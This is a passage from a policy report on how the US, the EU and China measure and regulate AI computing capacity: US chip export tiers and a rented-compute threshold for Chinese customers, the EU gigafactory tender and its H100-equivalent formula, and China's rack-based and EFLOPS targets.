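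For the next 18 months the rule remained in law but had no practical effect. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO's May 2026 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the quotas were still legally in effect and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule, effective 19 November 2026.

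### The draft tiers of March 2026

Before that, the Commerce Department considered a different set of tiers. In late February 2026 it sent other agencies a draft rule based on the size of the order, with no division of countries into three groups. Reuters journalist Karen Freifeld and Tom's Hardware described its main provisions:

- Orders of up to 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips would go through a quick approval process.
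- Medium-sized projects would need the department's permission before they could even apply for a licence. Buyers would have to disclose their business activities and might face inspections.
- Foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would need assurances between governments.
- At 200,000 chips or more, the United States would also seek investment in American data centres or security guarantees.

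For the top tier, Freifeld presents investment and security guarantees as alternatives, while Tom's Hardware expected the department to require both. According to Tom's Hardware, this tier applied to chips operated by one entity in one country, so it tracked the size of a single facility more closely than a national quota would. Neither account covers orders between 100,000 and 200,000 chips.

The tiers were far larger than the 2025 limits. The table converts them into H100-equivalents using 16-bit speed, TPP, and the index the EU uses for its gigafactories.

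| Draft tier | By 16-bit speed | By TPP | By the EU's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB300s | 2,500 | 3,800 | 4,550 |
| 100,000 GB300s | 253,000 | 379,000 | 455,000 |
| 200,000 GB300s | 506,000 | 758,000 | 910,000 |

The top tier began at 15 times the 2025 country quota in TPP, the unit the bureau used to set that quota, and at 18 times by the EU's index. Even 100,000 GB300s, at 6 billion TPP, would have exceeded the highest ceiling for a national validated operator. Crossing into a higher tier would only have added conditions, whereas a Tier 2 country that had used up its quota in 2025 would have been refused more chips.

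The draft was also stricter in that its licence requirements would have applied to America's closest allies. A German company could have bought 200,000 chips for use in Germany without a licence under the Diffusion Rule, whereas the same order under the draft would have led to talks between the two governments and perhaps a demand for investment. Tom's Hardware therefore judged parts of the draft more burdensome than the rule it was meant to replace.

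The department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the government's notice gave no reason. An American official told Freifeld that the discussions had been preliminary, and a former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration. The bureau's November changes do not include the tiers.

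### What governs large exports in late 2026

The rules now depend mainly on where the buyer is and whom the data centre serves. The November rule restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass chips on. In those five countries, American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The rule's summary lists no national quotas to replace the old ones. Poland, for example, had a quota under the 2025 rule but is on neither list now, so a Polish operator appears to face no numerical limit unless it serves certain foreign customers.

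The US government has negotiated terms with the Gulf states case by case. According to Tom's Hardware, licences for NVIDIA and another chipmaker, Cerebras, to supply the United Arab Emirates required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. Freifeld reports that Saudi Arabia also agreed to invest in the United States. Neither report gives the number of chips involved. An investment condition does not limit the size of a facility, since a buyer with enough money can meet it at any scale. One-for-one investment would raise the cost of hardware for foreign buyers by less than the doubling Tom's Hardware calculates, because the matching investment buys an American asset that may earn a return.

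The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of exports of some less powerful chips to China, but caps shipments of each chip at half its volume in the United States. The cap limits China's total supply of each chip, but one Chinese company could still put its purchases into a single large cluster.

Chinese companies cannot avoid the licence requirement by importing chips through a foreign subsidiary. The bureau confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026 (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). This had been unclear since the department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

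The government is also promoting exports. On 16 March 2026, three days after the draft was withdrawn, another Commerce Department office invited American consortia to propose complete packages of AI technology to sell abroad. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a two-track policy of tighter review for chip exports and promotion of American systems.

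### A limit on computing power rented to Chinese companies

The most specific threshold now in force applies to rented chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is. It also covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot import chips for local customers and then freely switch them to Chinese customers.

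The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. Two full racks of GB300s, with 144 chips, fall below it, and three exceed it. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, so the threshold covers clusters much smaller than those used for the largest training runs.

According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau adds together data centres that share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. This stops an operator from staying below the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among its own connected sites. But like the 2024 reporting proposal, the definition could group sites whose connections are too slow for training. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and expects companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding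 up sites.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Data centres that do not obtain one may face restrictions on future exports to them.

### Whether governments should count chips

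Officials in the Biden administration wanted to spread American AI technology while keeping very large clusters out of the wrong hands. Without a limit on each country's total, the bureau could approve ten harmless-looking orders of 20,000 chips for one country and end up allowing 200,000 there without having decided to. A limit per buyer addresses a more specific danger, which is that a single company can connect its chips to train one large model. Chips belonging to rival companies are harder to combine.

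Besides setting quotas, the Diffusion Rule prohibited validated operators from training the most advanced closed models outside Tier 1 without permission. This prohibition would make the quotas less important if inspectors could reliably detect such training. Otherwise, the quotas would at least keep most operators' clusters small. The high ceilings for validated operators show that the bureau was willing to accept very large clusters run by companies it trusted.

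President Trump's Commerce Department called the Diffusion Rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but its November rule also counts computing power. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, it counts what a data centre supplies to Chinese customers, wherever the machines are. The bureau expects this to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. Both administrations have treated access to large amounts of computing power as a security risk, and they disagree mainly about whose access to limit.

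Quotas for entire countries can harm diplomatic relations, which is a strong argument against them. The Diffusion Rule divided the EU by giving France and Germany privileges that it denied to Poland and Portugal. A limit on Chinese customers treats these countries alike, but it also creates diplomatic problems. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened to respond if the United States acted unilaterally. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter export controls, so governments with no quota may still come under pressure.

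Smuggling is a problem for both approaches. The bureau counted licensed exports against the quotas, so its total would have missed chips smuggled into a country and still included chips smuggled out. The November licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries let officials check buyers before chips are exported. A quota would also limit how many chips were available locally to divert, but it would restrict honest buyers too.

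A more serious weakness of counting chips by location is that a Chinese company can train a model on chips it rents abroad. In 2009 and 2014, the bureau took the position that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), American controls therefore did not stop foreign data centres from renting out chips to customers who could not legally import them. The Diffusion Rule restricted rented access for training the most advanced models but expressly allowed validated operators to rent out chips for serving those models.

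The November rule only partly closes this gap. Its threshold measures the computing power available at one time, regardless of how long a customer uses it. A customer renting 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold of 12 million TPP, while one renting 800 for a day exceeds it, even though the first can do more than 300 times as much computation. A Chinese company might also rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers. This would work poorly for training one large model but could work well for serving one, since separate data centres can answer separate users.

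Fixed limits also become outdated, and whether they tighten or loosen depends on the unit. At the growth rate found by Pilz and colleagues, the largest AI supercomputer would reach about 2.5 × 10^21 operations per second by the end of 2027. A country quota of 50,000 H100s, about a quarter of the leading system in March 2025, would then equal only 2% of the largest. A limit on the number of chips would loosen instead. If performance per chip keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, 200,000 of the latest chips will provide about four times as much computing power after three years.

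## The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

The EU uses computing power to decide which data centres receive public money, whereas American officials have used it to decide whom to monitor and whom to refuse. A consortium that wants support for an "AI gigafactory" must commit to a minimum number of H100-equivalents. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, has published the formula for converting other chips into that unit.

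The AI factories, a programme that dates from 2024, are a tier below the gigafactories. They are public supercomputing centres equipped for AI, which researchers, start-ups and other companies can use.

### From factories to gigafactories

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, which took effect on 20 January 2026, is the legal basis for the upper tier, gigafactories. Its definition of a gigafactory requires enough capacity to develop and serve very large models but sets no numerical threshold.

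In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose, the Council wrote that the next generation of frontier models would probably need facilities with at least three to four times as many of the most advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI factories have. The binding articles refer to "the scale of an AI gigafactory" without defining it, so EuroHPC JU can change the minimum in a later tender without asking the Council to amend the law.

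The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a preparatory note, put the largest AI factory at 25,000 advanced chips and a gigafactory at more than 100,000. The 25,000 figure was never a legal ceiling. An AI factory may grow into a gigafactory, and the EU money it has already received then counts towards the EU's share of the larger project.

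The regulation contains a second relative threshold. A national AI or supercomputing facility can receive an official EuroHPC seal if it performs at least as well as "any" of the established EuroHPC supercomputers, which could mean the weakest of them or all of them.

### The two lots

In July 2026 EuroHPC JU converted the ratio into absolute numbers. Its baseline is JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, with an estimated 24,000 H100-equivalents. Three to four times that is 72,000 to 96,000. The tender's minimums are slightly higher, at 75,000 and 100,000, which are exactly three and four times the 25,000 in the Council's note.

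| | Lot 1: medium-scale | Lot 2: large-scale |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number of gigafactories | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, Phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, Phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power, Phase 1 (indicative) | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW |
| Minimum IT load, Phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU contribution per project, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU contribution per project, Phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

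An operator has up to 18 months after signing its contract to start Phase 1, and public payments then run for five years. Phase 2 begins when the EU has money for it, and the operator then has 12 months to expand.

The first phase of a Lot 1 gigafactory would have 25,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as JUPITER. Bidders must submit a binding plan for reaching full size, but the EU has committed money only for Phase 1. Further funding depends on the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget, which is still under negotiation. Without that money, a facility called a gigafactory could remain no larger than an existing AI factory for years.

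### The money

EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. The regulation allowed the EU either to pay part of the equipment cost or to buy computing time in advance, and the tender uses the second method. In Phase 1, the public buyers will split the computing time they buy between managed tools for developing models and ready-to-use AI services, 50–50 in Lot 1 and 60–40 in Lot 2.

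The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of what the operator spends on computing equipment, and the participating governments must at least match the EU's contribution. If they match it exactly, public buyers cover at most 34% of the equipment cost. The consortium must fund the rest, plus the building and its running costs.

Because of the 17% cap, a Lot 2 operator would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment to receive the full €1 billion from the EU. That is more than EuroHPC JU's estimate for an entire gigafactory. A project that spent €5 billion entirely on equipment could receive at most €850 million.

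The EU's share across all seven projects is €1 billion in Phase 1 and up to €4 billion in Phase 2. Matching national money brings the total to €10 billion, and Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Four-fifths of the public funding is for Phase 2, although Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) described almost €10 billion as available.

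A consortium's members need a combined average turnover above €200 million a year. In the past three years, they must also have built and operated a data centre of at least 5 megawatts, which is only one-thirtieth of the power a Lot 2 gigafactory needs.

### How points rise with size

A bid that does not credibly reach the minimum number of H100-equivalents in both phases is excluded. Above the minimum, extra computing power earns points up to a cap. EuroHPC JU ranks the remaining bids with this formula:

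final score = 0.5 × quality + 0.25 × scale and services + 0.25 × price

Each part is worth up to 100 points. The quality part covers the technical plan, the expected benefit to Europe and the finances. In the scale and services part, scale is worth up to 50 points, 25 for each phase. In each phase, the points rise linearly from 5 at the minimum to 25 at the cap.

| | H100-equivalents for 5 points | H100-equivalents for 25 points |
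|---|---|---|
| Lot 1, Phase 1 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Lot 1, Phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Lot 2, Phase 1 | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Lot 2, Phase 2 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

A Lot 2 bidder that plans for 200,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 2 instead of 100,000 therefore gains 20 points for scale, which add 5 points to its final score. A Lot 1 bidder gains the same 5 points by adding only 25,000 H100-equivalents. Operators may build beyond the caps, but they receive no extra points or EU money for doing so.

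### Gigafactories on several sites

Biden's reporting order counted only machines in a single data centre. The EU lets a consortium combine the capacity of several sites, provided that one of them has at least 75,000 H100-equivalents. Two linked sites with 60,000 each would not qualify for either lot, despite having 120,000 in total.

The rule prevents a consortium from assembling a gigafactory out of many ordinary data centres. The regulation also requires "very high speed, high bandwidth networks" between sites, but it sets no minimum speed, so the evaluators will have to judge whether the sites work as one system.

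If the sites are in different countries, each country may have only one. When just one site is full-scale, the EU divides its money in proportion to the computing power at each. In EuroHPC JU's example, a Lot 2 project has 40,000 H100-equivalents in one country and 10,000 in another during Phase 1, so the first site would receive four-fifths of the EU's money. If two sites in different countries are both full-scale, they receive equal shares.

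The qualifying and scoring rules count capacity differently. According to the tender, a project with 75,000 H100-equivalents in one country and 50,000 in another would qualify for Lot 2, because the total exceeds 100,000. But an annex counts only full-scale sites when awarding points for scale, which leaves 75,000. That is below the bottom of the Lot 2 scale, and the tender does not specify a score for such a bid.

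### The formula for H100-equivalents

All these minimums and caps depend on how many H100s another chip is worth. EuroHPC JU calculates this in four steps.

The first step converts the chip's memory bandwidth into a limit on speed at each precision:

M = I × BW / f

BW is the bandwidth in bytes per second. I is the number of operations the chip performs per byte if it uses each number once and discards it. Its value is 0.125 for 32-bit numbers, 0.25 for 16-bit, 0.5 for 8-bit and 1 for 4-bit. The factor f is 0.001 by default.

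The second step combines this limit with the chip's arithmetic speed, C:

P = 1 / (1/M + 1/C)

This adds the time spent fetching data to the time spent calculating with it. If the two limits are equal, the result is half of either. Fast arithmetic therefore raises a chip's result only to a limited extent when its memory is slow.

The third step multiplies the result for each precision by a fixed weight and adds the products. The weights are 5% for 32-bit arithmetic, 35% for 16-bit, 37.5% for 8-bit and 22.5% for 4-bit. The 16-bit weight is split equally between two floating-point formats, and the 8-bit and 4-bit weights between floating-point and integer arithmetic. A chip scores zero for any format it does not support.

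Finally, the total is divided by 501.08, the official total for the H100.

Readers can reproduce the H100's total using only its bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and the dense speeds from NVIDIA's data sheet. Speeds in the table are in trillions of operations per second.

| Precision | Memory limit (M) | Arithmetic speed (C) | Combined (P) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
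| 32-bit | 419 | 67 | 57.8 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| 16-bit | 838 | 989 | 453.5 | 0.35 | 158.7 |
| 8-bit | 1,675 | 1,979 | 907.2 | 0.375 | 340.2 |
| 4-bit | 3,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 1.00 | 501.8 |

The result rounds to 501.80, but the official figure is 501.08, possibly because someone swapped two digits. The difference of about 0.14% is too small to matter to most bidders.

The formula favours low precision more than its weights suggest. Eight-bit arithmetic has a weight of 37.5% but supplies 68% of the H100's total, because the chip is faster at 8 bits and the formula, unlike the US measure TPP, does not correct for bit length. The EU index also excludes memory capacity and the network between chips, although evaluators judge the network separately.

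### Problems with the index

The tender calls for the speeds that a chip can sustain when thermally stable, "not a one-time peak", but the H100's official total matches the theoretical peaks on its data sheet. This puts bidders who follow the instructions at a disadvantage if they offer a chip that is not on the official list. For example, if a chip were identical to the H100 and sustained 70% of its peak arithmetic speed, such a bidder would calculate a score of 0.84 and would need about 20% more of these chips than of H100s to reach the same threshold.

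EuroHPC JU's explanation of the memory factor, f, also contradicts the formula. It says f reduces a chip's nominal bandwidth to the roughly 0.1% that is useful in practice, but the formula divides by 0.001, which multiplies the bandwidth by 1,000.

Dividing by 0.001 gives the more sensible result, so the error is probably in the explanation. At 16 bits, dividing assumes 250 operations for each byte fetched, which is realistic if the chip keeps numbers in its fast internal memory and reuses them. The H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so arithmetic and memory have a similar influence on its score. Multiplying by 0.001 would give a memory limit of less than a billion operations per second, and the chip's arithmetic speed would hardly affect the score.

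EuroHPC JU has published scores for 11 products. For the NVL72 racks, the score is for each chip.

| Product | Index score | Chips needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| NVIDIA RTX 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | 0.68 | 147,100 |
| NVIDIA B200 (single) | 3.20 | 31,300 |
| NVIDIA B300 (single) | 3.02 | 33,100 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (single) | 7.27 | 13,800 |
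| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 3.44 | 29,100 |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | 4.55 | 22,000 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 7.26 | 13,800 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.32 | 43,100 |
| AMD MI455X | 6.80 | 14,700 |
| Google TPU v7 | 3.34 | 29,900 |

The official score of 4.55 for the GB300 rack looks wrong. The formula gives exactly the official 3.44 for its predecessor, the GB200, using NVIDIA's dense speeds of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 trillion operations per second at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The GB300 is 50% faster in 4-bit floating-point arithmetic but has very little hardware for 8-bit integers, and its published speeds give a score of about 2.85. Even if it could do 4-bit integer arithmetic as fast as 4-bit floating-point, the score would be only 4.0.

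The published scores are also hard to reconcile with each other. A single B300 scores 6% lower than a single B200, but a B300-generation rack scores 32% higher than a B200-generation rack.

The difference between the published score and the formula could decide whether a bid qualifies. A facility with 20,000 GB300s has 91,000 H100-equivalents according to the published score, but 57,000 according to the formula, which is below the Lot 1 minimum for Phase 2. EuroHPC JU calls its list of scores "indicative" and its methodology "definitive and binding", so it is unclear which would prevail. Bidders have given up the right to contest the method.

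The index affects the price score too, because evaluators divide each bidder's hourly price per chip by the chip's index score. If one bidder offered GB300 racks and another offered single B300s, both at €3 per chip per hour, the adjusted prices would be €0.66 and €0.99. The first bidder would get 100 points for price and the second 66, which would put them 8.4 points apart in the final score. That is more than a Lot 2 bidder would gain by doubling its facility from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents.

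Measured performance counts for much less. Bidders must supply results from MLPerf, a set of industry tests that time real training and serving tasks. The results are worth up to 15 of the 100 technical points, or 3 points in the final score.

### What 100,000 H100-equivalents looks like

The Vera Rubin NVL72 succeeds the GB300. Each of its chips is equivalent to 7.26 H100s, so a consortium needs about 13,800 of them, in 192 racks, to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents.

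That is fewer chips than the 25,000 the Council attributed to the largest AI factory. A gigafactory can therefore meet a requirement for "three to four times the number" of advanced processors with about half as many chips as that factory. Measuring in H100-equivalents is reasonable because the newer chips are far more powerful, but it departs from the regulation's wording. Taken literally, that wording would mean 75,000 of the latest chips, or about 545,000 H100-equivalents.

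The minimum IT load of 150 megawatts looks far too large for a facility with 192 racks. It works out to about 780 kilowatts per rack, whereas the chips in a GB300 rack draw about 100 kilowatts at most. Even if each Vera Rubin rack needed 250 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, all 192 would use 48 megawatts, less than a third of the minimum.

EuroHPC JU probably based the figure on actual H100s. The requirement of 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100-equivalents works out to 1,500 watts each, the same as xAI's Colossus needed per chip. The indicative figures for Phase 1 are lower (500 to 1,250 watts per H100-equivalent in Lot 2), which leaves more room for efficient new hardware.

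Part of the gap may come from the tender's unusually broad definition of IT load, which includes supporting systems such as cooling and backup, but these systems would not triple a facility's power needs. EuroHPC JU may also want room for growth. With 150 megawatts, an operator could run 600 racks at 250 kilowatts each, which would provide about 314,000 H100-equivalents.

The power minimum is more flexible than the minimum number of H100-equivalents. A footnote allows bidders to propose a lower IT load if they justify it, and evaluators consider power when they award points. The H100-equivalent minimum is a condition of eligibility, with no such exception.

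A gigafactory might fall below the threshold for a large cluster in Biden's order. A minimum-size Lot 2 facility with 22,000 GB300s would have a dense 16-bit peak of 5.5 × 10^19 operations per second, about half that threshold. At 40% utilisation, it would need 53 days to perform 10^26 operations, compared with 29 days for 100,000 actual H100s.

### Whether Europe needs gigafactories

The European Commission argues for gigafactories mainly on the grounds of independence. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical opinion piece, quotes Commission president Ursula von der Leyen as saying that "a European AI is essential for our future independence". She expects gigafactories to help start-ups develop, train and deploy their next models. The Council says the existing AI factories are suited mainly to "middle-range" models.

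The Council's argument depends partly on how long a developer is willing to wait. A Lot 1 facility in its first phase, equipped with 5,500 GB300s, could perform 10^25 operations in about three weeks at 40% utilisation if it did nothing else. A bigger facility would finish sooner and could train larger models. It could also serve more users at once, which may matter more to European companies than training their own models.

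It is uncertain whether gigafactories will attract enough customers. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Deutsche Telekom has sold out its AI data centre in Munich and is doubling the number of chips there, in an expansion involving 20 megawatts and almost €250 million. But its chief executive, Tim Höttges, has set conditions for building a gigafactory because he thinks the tender provides for too little use of the capacity. This suggests that strong demand for a medium-sized site does not guarantee demand for one several times larger.

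Public purchases reduce this risk without removing it. Open Future describes them as guaranteed demand, but the guarantee is limited to about a third of the equipment cost, and most of the money is not yet committed. A gigafactory will therefore depend on commercial customers.

EuroHPC JU allows global cloud companies to become anchor customers, which buy large blocks of capacity and resell it. The services they run are exempt from the tender's general rules on European control and data storage, although the gigafactory must still screen their users. Such customers could help an operator fill its facility in the early years. A gigafactory could also meet the size threshold while providing much of its computing power through American companies, because every chip counts towards the threshold, regardless of who uses it.

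Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips will be foreign too. The American companies NVIDIA, AMD and Google designed every product on EuroHPC JU's list. Bidders are encouraged to add European chips by Phase 2, but only a European software system has a deadline, which is four years after operations begin.

This dependence exposes the gigafactories to US export policy. A full-size Lot 1 gigafactory would need about 16,500 GB300s at the published score, with a combined TPP of 989 million. That is more than the three-year quota of 790 million that Poland and Portugal each had under the Diffusion Rule. Those quotas are gone, but the US government could impose new limits after European taxpayers had paid for part of a facility.

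Size could also become a goal in itself. EuroHPC JU derived its thresholds from the size of Europe's largest AI factory and did not publish an estimate of how much computing power European users need. The scoring system limits this risk, since scale is worth at most 12.5 points in the final score, financial feasibility is worth 20, and bids must also pass a separate financial test. However, a consortium with firm customers for 60,000 H100-equivalents could not win support, while one with weaker demand could qualify by planning for 75,000. A lower minimum, with more points for signed customers, would reduce the risk but also move the programme away from its aim of training the largest models in Europe.

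### The state of the bidding

The original deadline for both lots was 12 November 2026. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported a postponement to 3 December after no bids arrived. The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and consortia often submit complicated bids at the last moment.

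On 5 November, EuroHPC JU extended the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. The regulation required governments to make those commitments before the call opened. No project can win a contract unless its host country has firmly promised money for Phase 1.

Lot 2 closed on 3 December. EuroHPC JU appears not to have published the number of bids, and its rules keep the outcome confidential until it has notified the bidders. Several groups had announced plans or taken steps towards bidding:

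- Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton joined forces for a Nordic-Baltic gigafactory, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.
- The Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for a project in Móra la Nova. Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026) gave its deadline as 3 December, which points to Lot 2.
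- The German cloud company Polarise (2026) said in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium.
- Rhein-Zeitung named Telekom and Schwarz Digits as contenders in July, though Höttges's conditions leave Telekom's participation uncertain.

Spain and Portugal show how difficult it is to fund the second phase. According to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026), they had committed €200 million to Phase 1, the exact national contribution that a Lot 2 project requires. For Phase 2, Spain had secured another €50 million, a sixteenth of the €800 million in national money that Lot 2 bidders must assume in their financial plans. In October the two countries still had no agreement on the gigafactory.

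Bids that pass the quality thresholds but do not win go on a reserve list for 12 months. EuroHPC JU can extend this period by up to 12 more months. If the EU finds more money, it will generally offer contracts to the highest-scoring projects from both lots.

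## China's computing centres

Chinese officials measure computing centres in standard racks and EFLOPS. Neither unit refers to a particular chip, whereas the EU converts every chip into H100s. A standard rack is a fixed amount of electrical power, and one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. National planning restrictions depend on the number of racks, while the headline targets are in EFLOPS.

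### Size classes by number of racks

The size classes come from January 2013 guidance on siting data centres. According to a later plan for green data-centre pilots, *国家绿色数据中心试点工作方案*, the issuing bodies included the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency. They counted a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts.

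| Class | Standard racks | Equivalent power |
|---|---|---|
| Small and medium | Fewer than 3,000 | Under 7.5 MW |
| Large | 3,000 to 9,999 | 7.5 to 25 MW |
| Super-large | 10,000 or more | 25 MW or more |

The number of standard racks can be very different from the number of physical racks. One GB300 rack, at about 100 kilowatts, counts as 40 standard racks, so 250 of them would make a super-large centre. The size of a standard rack also varies. When Shanghai invited proposals for new data centres in 2021, it counted 6 kilowatts per rack and generally wanted at least 3,000 racks. That many racks would total 18 megawatts by Shanghai's count and 7.5 megawatts under the national definition.

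These classes cover all data centres, including those with no AI chips. By the end of 2021, large and super-large centres held 80% of China's 5.2 million standard racks, according to *数据中心白皮书（2022 年）* (2022), a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute.

A centre's class affects where a developer can build it. Under the government's 2024 plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, new large and super-large centres (those with at least 3,000 racks) should go first to designated national hubs. If a city has had data centres running for at least a year and fewer than half of its racks are in use, officials should in principle plan no more such centres there.

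### Intelligent computing centres

Chinese policy separates "intelligent computing", which runs on AI chips, from general computing and supercomputing. *名词解释*, a glossary on the Beijing city government's website, defines an intelligent computing centre as infrastructure that uses clusters of servers with GPUs or similar chips to develop, train and serve AI models. The definition has no minimum size, so a room with 50 AI chips and a campus with 100,000 could both qualify.

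The three kinds of computing are often measured at different precisions. Shenzhen's targets for 2025 were 14 EFLOPS of general computing at 32 bits, 25 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at 16 bits and 2 EFLOPS of supercomputing at 64 bits. The total of 41 EFLOPS has no clear meaning because it mixes precisions.

### The national targets

In October 2023 six government bodies set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, for intelligent computing. The targets appear in MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*. Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023) put the total at 197 EFLOPS in August 2023.

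Since then, officials have mostly publicised figures for intelligent computing. The table converts these into H100-equivalents, assuming they all use 16-bit arithmetic, though the sources specify 16-bit only for June and September 2026.

| Date | Intelligent computing (EFLOPS) | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 725 | 730,000 | Outside estimate |
| June 2025 | 788 | 800,000 | Official |
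| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million | Official |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million | Official |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million | Official |
| 2030 | 9,800 | 9.9 million | Official target |

The 2024 estimate by the market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur comes from Huanqiu's *智能算力规模增长超七成释放啥信号*. The official figures come from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026), Zhou and Tang's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026), and Zhou and Zhao's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026).

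The September 2026 figure was 146% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025. China therefore appears to have reached more than three times its 2025 target with intelligent computing alone.

However, the target and the later figures probably use different precisions. The National Data Administration repeated the goal of 300 EFLOPS in May 2025, as Wang (2025) reported in *不断壮大数字领域新质生产力*. China already had about 750 EFLOPS of intelligent computing that March by the measure officials now use, so the goal would have made no sense in that measure. A 32-bit target would explain the mismatch, since an H100 is about 15 times slower at 32 bits than at 16. China very likely met the target at 32 bits too, because its 2023 total needed to grow by only about half, but the 16-bit figures cannot prove it.

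According to *《信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划》印发* (Cui, 2026), the 2030 target is one of 13 main indicators in MIIT's five-year plan for the communications industry. To reach 9,800 EFLOPS by then, capacity would have to grow about 37% a year from September 2026. If it kept growing at 146% a year, China would reach the target in the spring of 2028.

### Clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 cards

Ministries, state researchers and manufacturers also describe clusters by their number of "cards", circuit boards that each carry an AI chip. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) recommends clusters of 10,000 high-end cards for the initial training of large general-purpose models. For fine-tuning, serving or training small models, it considers a few hundred PFLOPS enough (1,000 PFLOPS make one EFLOPS).

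MIIT's five-year plan calls for the "orderly" deployment of clusters with 10,000, 100,000 or more cards and for greater use of Chinese chips. CCTV News' *十万卡集群将越来越多，事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026) reproduces the passage, which does not link funding, permits or reporting duties to either number or set a minimum card speed. The cluster sizes are therefore an ambition and have no legal effect of their own.

Some local subsidies depend on computing power. Guangzhou has offered up to 10 million yuan to new projects in industrial parks with at least 2,000 PFLOPS of intelligent computing. Reaching that threshold takes about 2,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or about 1,000 at 8-bit precision.

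By the end of September 2026, China had 52 facilities with at least 10,000 cards, according to Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a state institute. Eastmoney's *2030年中国智能算力规模有望冲击10000EFLOPS* (2026) reports that such facilities can now use Chinese technology throughout, from chips to cooling, but it does not give the number of the 52 that do.

It is harder to establish that any cluster has 100,000 Chinese chips in operation:

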